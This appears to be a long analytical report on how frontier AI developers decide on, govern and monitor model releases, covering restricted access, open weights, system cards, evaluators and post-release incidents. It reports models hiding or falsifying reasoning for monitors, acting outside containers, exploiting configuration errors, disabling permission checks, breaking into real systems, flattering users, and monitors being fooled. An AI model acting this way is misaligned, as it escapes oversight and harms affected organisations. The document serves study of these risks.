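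A head start helps only if users install the repairs before attackers work out what the repairs were for. Users now have little time to do this. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the core of Windows. A hospital that takes a month to install updates could be exposed for nearly all of that month. Many open-source projects also rely on a few volunteers, who may not be able to handle a sudden increase in bug reports. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. This funding helps pay for finding and fixing flaws, but it doesn't ensure that users install the updates.

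Restricting access also requires a company to know who is using its models, and Anthropic's record on this is mixed. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to the company's "most dangerous AI" within days of its launch. The Next Web reported that the contractors chatted for eleven months with Anthropic models that lacked biological weapons filters. Limits on outsiders could not have prevented the incidents inside Anthropic, where staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24, six weeks before the announcement.

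Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more vetted organisations in over fifteen countries, and in October it opened a wider programme, with three tiers of access, that security teams can apply to join. Each expansion gives more defenders access, including smaller ones that were unlikely to be on the first list. It also means that the company has to check more accounts and that attackers have more they could steal.

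### One model in two forms

In April, Anthropic said it hoped to eventually offer abilities like those of Mythos Preview to everyone, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses. It planned to try these safeguards first on a new Opus model, where a failure would matter less. By June 9 it considered them strong enough and released one new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, for the Glasswing partners.

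The two forms have the same parameters. In Fable 5, separate classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Anthropic argued that this was a far better experience than a refusal. It also admitted that it had made the classifiers too broad in order to release the model sooner.

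The filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected biologists much more often. Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8 because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. A biologist paying for Fable 5, which cost twice as much as the Opus models, would often get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic promised some researchers a version without these filters.

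Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. A law firm or hospital that had agreed with its clients to keep no such records might still have been unable to use these models.

The evidence that the safeguards worked was good, though not conclusive. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks with its classifiers on, but nobody in those tests was trying to get round them. Participants in a bug bounty did try, and found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Since a determined criminal group could spend longer than either, Anthropic's stated aim was to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough for it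 to catch them before anyone used them widely.

A successful jailbreak of Fable 5 would be more useful to an attacker than one of a weaker model, because it would get past the filter to the full abilities of Mythos 5. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. A developer that trained a separate, less capable model for the public would avoid this problem, but it would have to pay for the training and its customers would get a worse model.

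One of Fable 5's filters had a different purpose. It covered work on building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train models across thousands of them. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers who might have weaker safeguards. It called these measures "competitive use safeguards" in one of the card's headings, and they also protect its business. Outsiders cannot tell from the filter alone how much each motive counted.

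A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Because the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, the company switched both models off for everyone that evening, Fortune (2026) reported. Any customer who had built a product on Fable 5 had to do without it until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

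Anthropic has kept the same arrangement since. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, with Mythos 5.2 available to vetted security teams and life scientists. The company is also preparing a system that would run its safety monitoring on data the customer stores, which should suit businesses that cannot let Anthropic keep their records.

### The model Anthropic kept

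Only Anthropic's staff had access to Model 2, an internal system slightly more capable than Mythos 5. They used it heavily to write code, run agents and generate training data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains and tests but doesn't intend to release, and did not say that the model was too dangerous.

Outsiders suspected that Anthropic might have had other reasons for not releasing Model 2. thezvi suggested that the model might be specialised for Anthropic's own work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors move faster. Its scores fit the first explanation best. Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead on an index of general ability, but it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The scores also fit the third explanation, since a company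 worried about speeding up its rivals would be especially reluctant to sell a model that is unusually good at AI research.

A model kept internal can still affect people outside the company. One of the models behind the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July was an internal research model, according to OPB's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The people whose systems it entered had no say in whether Anthropic built or tested it.

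### Why downloadable weights are different

A developer can screen, monitor and update a model that runs on its own servers, but anyone who downloads a model's weights (its parameters) can run it without these protections. A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but users can remove it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own examples. As with GPT-2, the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

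A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs to know what the model could do after a skilled attacker has retrained it. OpenAI tried to find this out in 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes how OpenAI's staff acted as the attacker. They trained the larger model to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, to make it as good as they could at dangerous tasks. For biology, they gave it a web browser and problems related to creating threats. For hacking, they trained it on security exercises in which the goal is to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

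The retrained model still did worse at biology and hacking than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below High in both areas. Compared with the open-weight models already available, it was at most slightly better at biology and no better than the best of them at hacking. OpenAI published the weights that August, partly because of these results.

This was a much harder test than asking the finished model harmful questions and counting its refusals. OpenAI had better training methods and more computing power than most attackers, so its result was a reasonable estimate of the worst they could do at the time. But published weights stay available for years, and attackers will get better tools and training data. The comparison with other open-weight models measured marginal risk, so it would have become easier to pass whenever a less careful company published a stronger model.

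Some of the best-known Chinese developers published less demanding tests that year. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 included jailbreak attempts against it and three other open-weight models, but these tested the model as released, without hostile retraining. DeepSeek, writing about R1 in *Nature*, acknowledged that further training could compromise a public model's safety protections. It rated R1's own safety as moderate, and as better when combined with an outside risk control system, which someone running a downloaded copy can leave out. Readers of a report on a current open-weight model can check whether the developer retrained the model to be harmful before testing, and how much of the measured safety depends on software that users can remove.

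There are good reasons to accept some of this risk. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can examine its internal workings. It also can't be switched off overnight, as Fable 5 was. These benefits may easily outweigh the loss of the power to recall a model if it is well short of dangerous abilities. Before releasing the weights of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, a developer would have to be confident that no later discovery would make it regret the release.

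Open-weight models also limit what developers can achieve by restricting access to other models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of such models is closing its capability gap with the United States. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. If that estimate applies to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a model with similar hacking skills by about November. Glasswing's restrictions would then have given defenders about half a year, which helps only with the flaws they fixed in that time.

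### Whether the strongest models should stay inside

By November, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether to stop releasing new frontier models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed their company could release them safely. Insiders debated whether to reserve future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

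The employees' concerns were largely about control. In internal tests, the sources said, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some hid their reasoning or wrote out a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Restricting such a model to staff would keep it from criminals, but it would still be working inside the company that trains its successors, where it might have access to code, training data and security systems. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of one recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

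Keeping a model internal therefore works well against misuse but poorly against misalignment. A company that thinks its model might deceive staff has more reason to limit what the model can access, or to stop using it, than to worry about who can buy it.

Mills describes a compromise in which companies would keep their strongest models internal but let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. For example, an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude, and other mathematicians could check the proof without using or trusting the model. Few results are as easy to check as a formal proof. If a hidden model wrote a bank's software or designed a drug, the customer would have to rely much more on the developer's assurance that the model had not introduced a flaw.

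Keeping models internal would also make it harder for outsiders to find their faults. A public model has millions of users, including researchers and journalists who look for its mistakes, whereas the public learns about an internal model mostly from what its developer chooses to disclose. In a letter published in September, Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers, the sealed environments meant to hold them (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). California requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use, but the public can't read those summaries.

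Outsiders can also scrutinize models before they are released. METR (2026) argues that periodically assessing a whole company's risks is a much more promising way to study misalignment than assessing one model when it goes public. Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2 in a periodic report shows what this can reveal. An evaluator with regular access to internal models could notice a problem months before the public would, although far fewer people would be looking than after a public release.

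It is harder to see how an evaluator could deal with the power that exclusive access would give a company. If a company's models can do research, write software and find security flaws better than anyone else's, the few people who control them gain an advantage over customers, competitors and governments. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought, considers an extreme case in which a small group uses such an advantage to seize power. Leaders who attempt this today need soldiers and officials to cooperate, but sufficiently capable AI could do their work instead. Ordinary commercial advantage is a more immediate concern. An AI analyst told Axios in August that Anthropic would most likely be first to reach artificial general intelligence if other developers slowed down and it did not pause internally.

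Releasing every model to everyone would spread this power, but it would also give hacking and weapons skills to people who want to use them. Vetted access spreads it to fewer people, and the developer usually chooses them. The first Glasswing partners included some of the world's largest technology companies. That made sense for protecting widely used software, but it gave an early advantage to firms that already had many advantages. An independent body could choose the partners instead, and Anthropic has suggested that one might eventually run large cybersecurity projects like this. Until an independent body does this, a developer that keeps a model for itself or a chosen few could at least publish its criteria for access and let an outside evaluator check what its own staff use the model for.

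## Who signs off and what is published

At the largest AI developers, the chief executive or senior staff who report to the chief executive decide whether to release a model. Safety teams advise them, and a board can usually intervene. Companies have described several releases they delayed or restricted, but there is no documented case of a safety team or a board stopping a release the chief executive wanted.

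### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the members of the internal Safety Advisory Group and approves or rejects its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions on those recommendations, and the board can reverse a decision after reviewing it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index recommends removing the ability of OpenAI's leadership to override the group. The group could then block a release, but the final decision would rest with people whom the chief executive appoints. A smaller change would be to publish every override, so that customers and officials knew when OpenAI had released a model against the group's advice.

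Since September 2024, OpenAI's board safety committee has had the authority to delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. An earlier check of this kind failed in late 2022, when Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without first getting approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

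In November 2026, OpenAI described a longer series of checks in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage.

During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. Before employees use a model more widely, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees then use the model, which has access to the internet and company systems. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the alerts from this internal use. Outside parties also test its most capable models before release.

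The review before staff use fills a gap. In July, the Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad use inside the company. OpenAI had just seen the need for this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

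OpenAI has stopped or delayed other work too. EconoTimes reports that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, among other models, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. These cases are good evidence that the company will accept delays, but little evidence of what happens when staff and executives disagree. Only one delay had a clear public decision-maker. In July 2025, the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenAI's open-weight model would wait for more safety tests. OpenAI released it the following month.

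### Anthropic

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. The officer is responsible for making the policy work. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over the role in October 2024, so the person checking the models also had a large part in building them. Anthropic rewrote much of the policy in 2026 but says its current governance commitments are similar to the earlier ones.

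Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the Trust to gain the power to elect a majority of the directors over time. That is considerable power over who runs the company, but trustees who objected to an imminent release would have to persuade the existing directors to act, because replacing them would take much longer than a launch.

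In its best-known act of restraint, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, although its policy did not require this. The decision is evidence that the company is willing to hold back a model, but it doesn't indicate that the officer, the board or the Trust would overrule a chief executive who wanted to release one.

The August risk report covers a review that Anthropic carries out before internal deployment. It also includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. A model may well catch a weak argument or missing evidence, but it can hardly provide independent assurance that Claude models aren't hiding something.

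### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In the February 2025 edition of its framework, Google named three internal councils that might review its plans when a model approached a dangerous level, but it did not say which would prevail in a dispute. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executives. Google initially restricted its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, so somebody at the company can limit a release, but outsiders don't know who.

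In its February 2025 framework, Meta left the review of its researchers' risk ratings to "senior-level decision-makers". xAI promised in its August 2025 framework to appoint "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. The Future of Life Institute objects that xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision. Without such a procedure, a risk owner could correctly report a failed test and still have no say over the launch. No named official at either company is publicly known to have stopped a release on safety grounds.

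| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who could overrule the decision | Known delay or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board | GPT-6.1 Astra held back; open-weight model delayed in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Safety and testing teams | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, whose members the Trust helps to choose | Mythos Preview limited to selected partners |
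| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Not clear from outside | Not clear from outside | Gemini 4 Argon restricted at first |
| Meta | Internal and external researchers | Senior decision-makers | Not clear from outside | None publicly attributed to a safety official |
| xAI | Risk owners | Not clear from outside | Not clear from outside | None publicly attributed to a safety official |

### How to read a system card

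System cards can run to hundreds of pages, mostly test results. Readers who want to know why the company released the model can get through one faster by looking for five things.

Readers can look for five things in a company's published case for releasing a model. The first is the claim in the company's exact words, because "We found no evidence of sabotage" is a much weaker claim than "the model is unlikely to commit sabotage". The second is the evidence for that specific claim, including which version of the model the company tested and whether its safeguards were on. The third is the gaps the company admits, which often appear in a limitations section far from the headline result. The fourth is the reason for releasing the model despite those gaps. The company might argue that the model lacks a skill it would need to cause harm, that another safeguard covers the gap, or that the benefits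 are worth the risk. The fifth is the person or body that accepted the remaining risk.

The fourth item deserves the most attention. A company can openly admit a weakness without explaining why it released the model anyway, leaving the impression that admitting the problem has dealt with it. If the card doesn't include that explanation, it is a record of tests and only partly a record of a decision.

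Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 includes two findings that were uncomfortable for the company.

| What to look for | Influence campaigns | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The test was inconclusive | Catastrophic risk is "low rather than very low" |
| Evidence | A version without safeguards scored in the range linked to a threshold | Monitoring of internal use, and the argument in the August risk report |
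| Admitted gap | Scores clustered near the top, and the people in the test were simulated | Rare cases of working around permission checks |
| Reason for proceeding | Anthropic's scaling policy has no manipulation threshold, so this result did not trigger its safeguards | The overall risk remained low in Anthropic's judgement |
| Who accepted the risk | Anthropic, under the roles its policy sets out | The same |

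The influence test could hardly have changed the decision, because a low score would have been reassuring and a high one led only to the conclusion that the test was inadequate. It would help to know what result would have made Anthropic wait, and when it expects to have a test that gives clear results.

For misalignment, the reader has to consult the separate August report, whose central argument concerned Mythos 5 and Model 2, not the model in the card. That argument may apply to a similar successor, but someone has to show that it does. Readers also had no outside opinion at the time of release, because METR did not publish its review of the misalignment section until October 20. Outsiders cannot tell whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagreed, or whether anyone on the staff objected.

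Companies have some good reasons for leaving dissent out. For example, employees may speak more freely if they know their names won't be published. A card could still include a paragraph on the strongest internal objection and the answer to it, without naming anyone.

### Missing and late cards

In 2025, three of the leading developers released important models without a card. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, and a spokesperson said it would not get a separate system card because it was "not a frontier model". A month later OpenAI put some of the model's test results on a new web page for safety evaluations. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at the company, argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting and was no more intelligent than o3, which already had a card. His argument is a reasonable case for a shorter document, but it leaves the company free to decide which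 of its models count as frontier.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025 and published a model card 22 days later, on April 16. Google said the release was experimental and that documentation would come with general availability. Critics found the six-page card thin. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the transparency commitments it had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Google maintained that it was keeping those commitments.

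xAI took longer. It launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 and published a card on August 20, six weeks later. The nearest thing to an explanation came from Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, who said soon after the launch that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Without the results, customers could not tell how it had done.

A model card published weeks after launch can still help researchers, but it comes too late to help customers decide whether to adopt the model at launch, or to help critics find mistakes before millions of people are using it. Staff who have to explain a decision in writing before launch may also notice that they can't, and publishing the card late weakens that check.

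The leading developers now usually publish a card or report at launch, when California's SB 53 requires a summary of their risk assessments. The excuses of 2025 would be harder to use under that law. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, so a company can no longer decide for itself whether a model is at the frontier. Calling a public release "experimental" would be a valid excuse only if the release's main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model. However, the law sets no standard for the summary's quality, and a company can meet the deadline with a document that leaves out the reasoning.

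### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The institute gathered evidence up to June 3 from public documents and a company survey, and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, graded each domain from A to F. The final scores are averages, and individual experts' grades are confidential.

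| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |

OpenAI had fallen from a C+ in the previous edition, while Meta had risen from a D. All five companies in the table did at least as well on information sharing as on governance. This fits the rest of the evidence, since publishing more test results is easier for a company than giving someone the power to stop a launch. The reviewers also thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

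The grades are informed opinions. Experts chose their own weights within each domain, so a narrow gap between two companies may reflect the panel's choices as much as differences between the companies. On some indicators, companies can also gain credit for agreeing with the institute, by answering its survey and by endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. The grades predate both Astra and OpenAI's November reviews. Even so, the gap between Anthropic's B and xAI's F on governance is too wide for these problems alone to explain.

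### Whether outside reviewers are independent

Outside reviewers cannot veto a release at any of these companies, but even a request for evidence can reveal a problem. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth of its models' break-ins. The company later found it because it had assembled transcripts to share with METR.

Reviewers with closer access to a developer can learn things that a system card is unlikely to reveal. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the notes and brainstorming behind the attack, as they could with a model that reasons in writing.

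The terms of reviewers' access determine how much of this is made public. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in March, it published separate reviews of the original and a revised draft, with an appendix on the differences. For the October review of misalignment, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company made no redactions and that they changed some wording and part of their method, but none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a veto can influence reviewers even if it is never used.

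The November terms were better for readers in one respect. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew how much they had to take on trust.

Dario Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in September, in which every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others.

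Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that such ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

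METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, but it accepted free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. METR used them mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Gyges points out that tokens are Anthropic's main product and that METR's could be worth millions of dollars.

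The other financial link is less direct. METR grew out of a research group that had funding from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has since received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

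The suspicion about RAND is weak without evidence, and free tokens are a smaller conflict than a fee, because METR cannot pay salaries with them. Losing access to the models would hurt METR more than losing the tokens. An evaluator whose work is studying frontier models has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the companies that own them, even if those companies pay it nothing.

METR is open about its social ties to Anthropic, which lets readers allow for possible bias but doesn't remove the need to do so. A reviewer with friends at a company is more likely to be too kind than too harsh, so the ties make METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report easier to believe and its agreement that the risk was low a little harder to believe.

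Staffing is a more practical limit. Bot Mutiny reports that the November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. That is enough to examine one question closely, but far too little to follow everything that a company of thousands does with its models, so for now an embedded team would have to choose a few areas to examine.

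To answer the objection about revocable access, Anthropic could sign a contract that guarantees an evaluator access for a fixed term and lets the evaluator announce publicly if the company ends it early. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the results. The fee would be small given the trust at stake. A public body or a fund with no investment in AI could choose and pay the reviewers, though in such a small field there may not be many people who understand frontier models and have no friends at the companies that build them.

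For models that reach its threshold for automated research, Anthropic plans to have at least one outside party review its risk reports, and that party must be "disinterested". METR thinks the company's models may already have passed the early warning threshold, so Anthropic may soon have to explain whether METR is disinterested or find a reviewer who is.

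## What happens when problems appear after release

Developers expect to find some of a model's faults only after release. This is reasonable up to a point, because short tests miss rare faults. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before deployment is still necessary, but that control should depend mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and incident handling.

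Monitoring is a good reason to release a model with unresolved safety problems only if it leads to action in time. The developer has to detect problems early, because being able to switch a model off within minutes offers little protection if a fault goes unnoticed for a year. It also has to decide in advance which findings will make it act. Finally, it needs a fix it can apply before the problem does serious harm or, if it has none, the willingness to withdraw the model even when customers rely on it.

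### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained on May 2 that the model had done well on its standard tests and that users in a small comparison had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and based its decision to release on the test and comparison results. It had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattery. A comparison based on what users liked was therefore unlikely to reveal the sycophancy.

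The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The problem was detected quickly because anyone could recognise it in a single conversation, and many users posted examples online. OpenAI had no defined trigger for withdrawing the update, but it could fix the problem easily because it still had the older model. Customers lost little from the withdrawal, since they got back the version they had used the week before.

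OpenAI said it would now treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even if user comparisons looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on checks, and let users who are willing to give feedback try models before launch. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns. Giving more weight to testers' impressions could help with faults nobody has thought to measure, but someone still has to decide how much unease is enough to delay a launch.

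### Grok's image edits

The problem was even easier to detect at xAI. Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to make them look sexualised, and Grok posted many of the results publicly.

On January 9, xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers, though people could still use Grok's separate app. Indonesia and Malaysia then temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12. Two days later, X said it would stop all users, including paying subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

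The first restriction, requiring payment, was a poor fit for the problem. It reduces the number of users and makes them easier to identify, but it does not protect people whose photographs are altered by subscribers. xAI could have switched off edits of real people while it built a better filter. The misuse was foreseeable, because apps for making fake nude pictures had existed for years, but xAI had no trigger that would make it stop the feature as soon as the first such images appeared. A later fix could not recall pictures that people had already copied.

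### The classifier gap

From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reported. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped someone seeking help with a known weapon.

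A setting meant for internal use had stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and turned off the log of what they would have flagged. Staff who looked for warnings would have found none, just as they would if the classifiers were working and nobody was misusing the models. A developer can tell these cases apart by regularly sending a harmful test question through every route to its models and checking that it triggers a warning.

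After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during those eleven months, which was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that the gap did no serious harm, provided Sonnet 5 could recognise a dangerous conversation.

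A few contractors exploited another flaw in the same platforms to get an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the access had been possible for several weeks. Measuring response time from discovery can therefore make a company look much better protected than it was.

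In another case, described in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), staff discovered the problem through the damage it caused. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored automatically gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent launched subagents with their permission checks disabled, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

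Anthropic does catch misuse it looks for. Its September threat intelligence report described people abusing its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). These cases show that the monitoring works where it is switched on and set up to detect that kind of misuse, but they are weak evidence about a platform that isn't connected to it.

### Break-ins found months later

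Anthropic began looking for break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started searching its test transcripts on July 23 and halted all its hacking evaluations that day. By July 24 it had found three of the four break-ins it now knows of. It notified the organisations on July 27, three days before it told the public. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

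The search took about a day, yet the earliest of the three cases dated from April. thezvi uses this delay to question Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal a model behaving badly. The fourth case reflects worse on the company's release process. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system. Anthropic already had the transcript when it decided to release the model, which launched in February, but nobody had noticed the break-in.

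Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. rud.is reports that the incidents behind the company's higher misalignment rating all occurred in a category of traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. If a monitor reads 0.2% of messages at random, a run must contain about 350 bad messages before the monitor has an even chance of reading one, and it must then recognise that the message is bad.

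In September, Anthropic (2026) tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three cases found in July. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the case involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify its actions as causing no real harm. Reviewing every transcript would not have helped if the monitor relied on the model's mistaken account of what it was doing.

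Anthropic at first accepted much the same account. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access. In September it said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the transcript, adding clues that the targets were real. The clues made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

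The right fix depends on the cause. If the only problem was an open internet connection, closing it would be enough. If the model also tends to explain away evidence that it is doing harm, closing the connection protects the next test, but customers still have a model with that tendency.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect. Outside testers now have to keep internet access off by default, confirm that each task can be solved, and tell the model which targets and actions are allowed.

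Even so, Mythos 5 remained available to vetted partners without its cybersecurity safeguards, and at the end of August Anthropic was still developing safety practices for those partners. It argued that the behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and that the safeguards on its public models would add protection. Its tests support the second point, since Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three cases. But many partners use Mythos 5 for security work, which is closer to the conditions of the incidents than most office work.

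In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models' output described the scenario as a simulation, which was true this time. The newer models are probably an improvement, but they protect only the customers who switch to them, and old models can stay on sale for a long time. Dubach (2026) notes that Opus 4.6 was still available in November and that Anthropic will not retire it before February 5, 2027.

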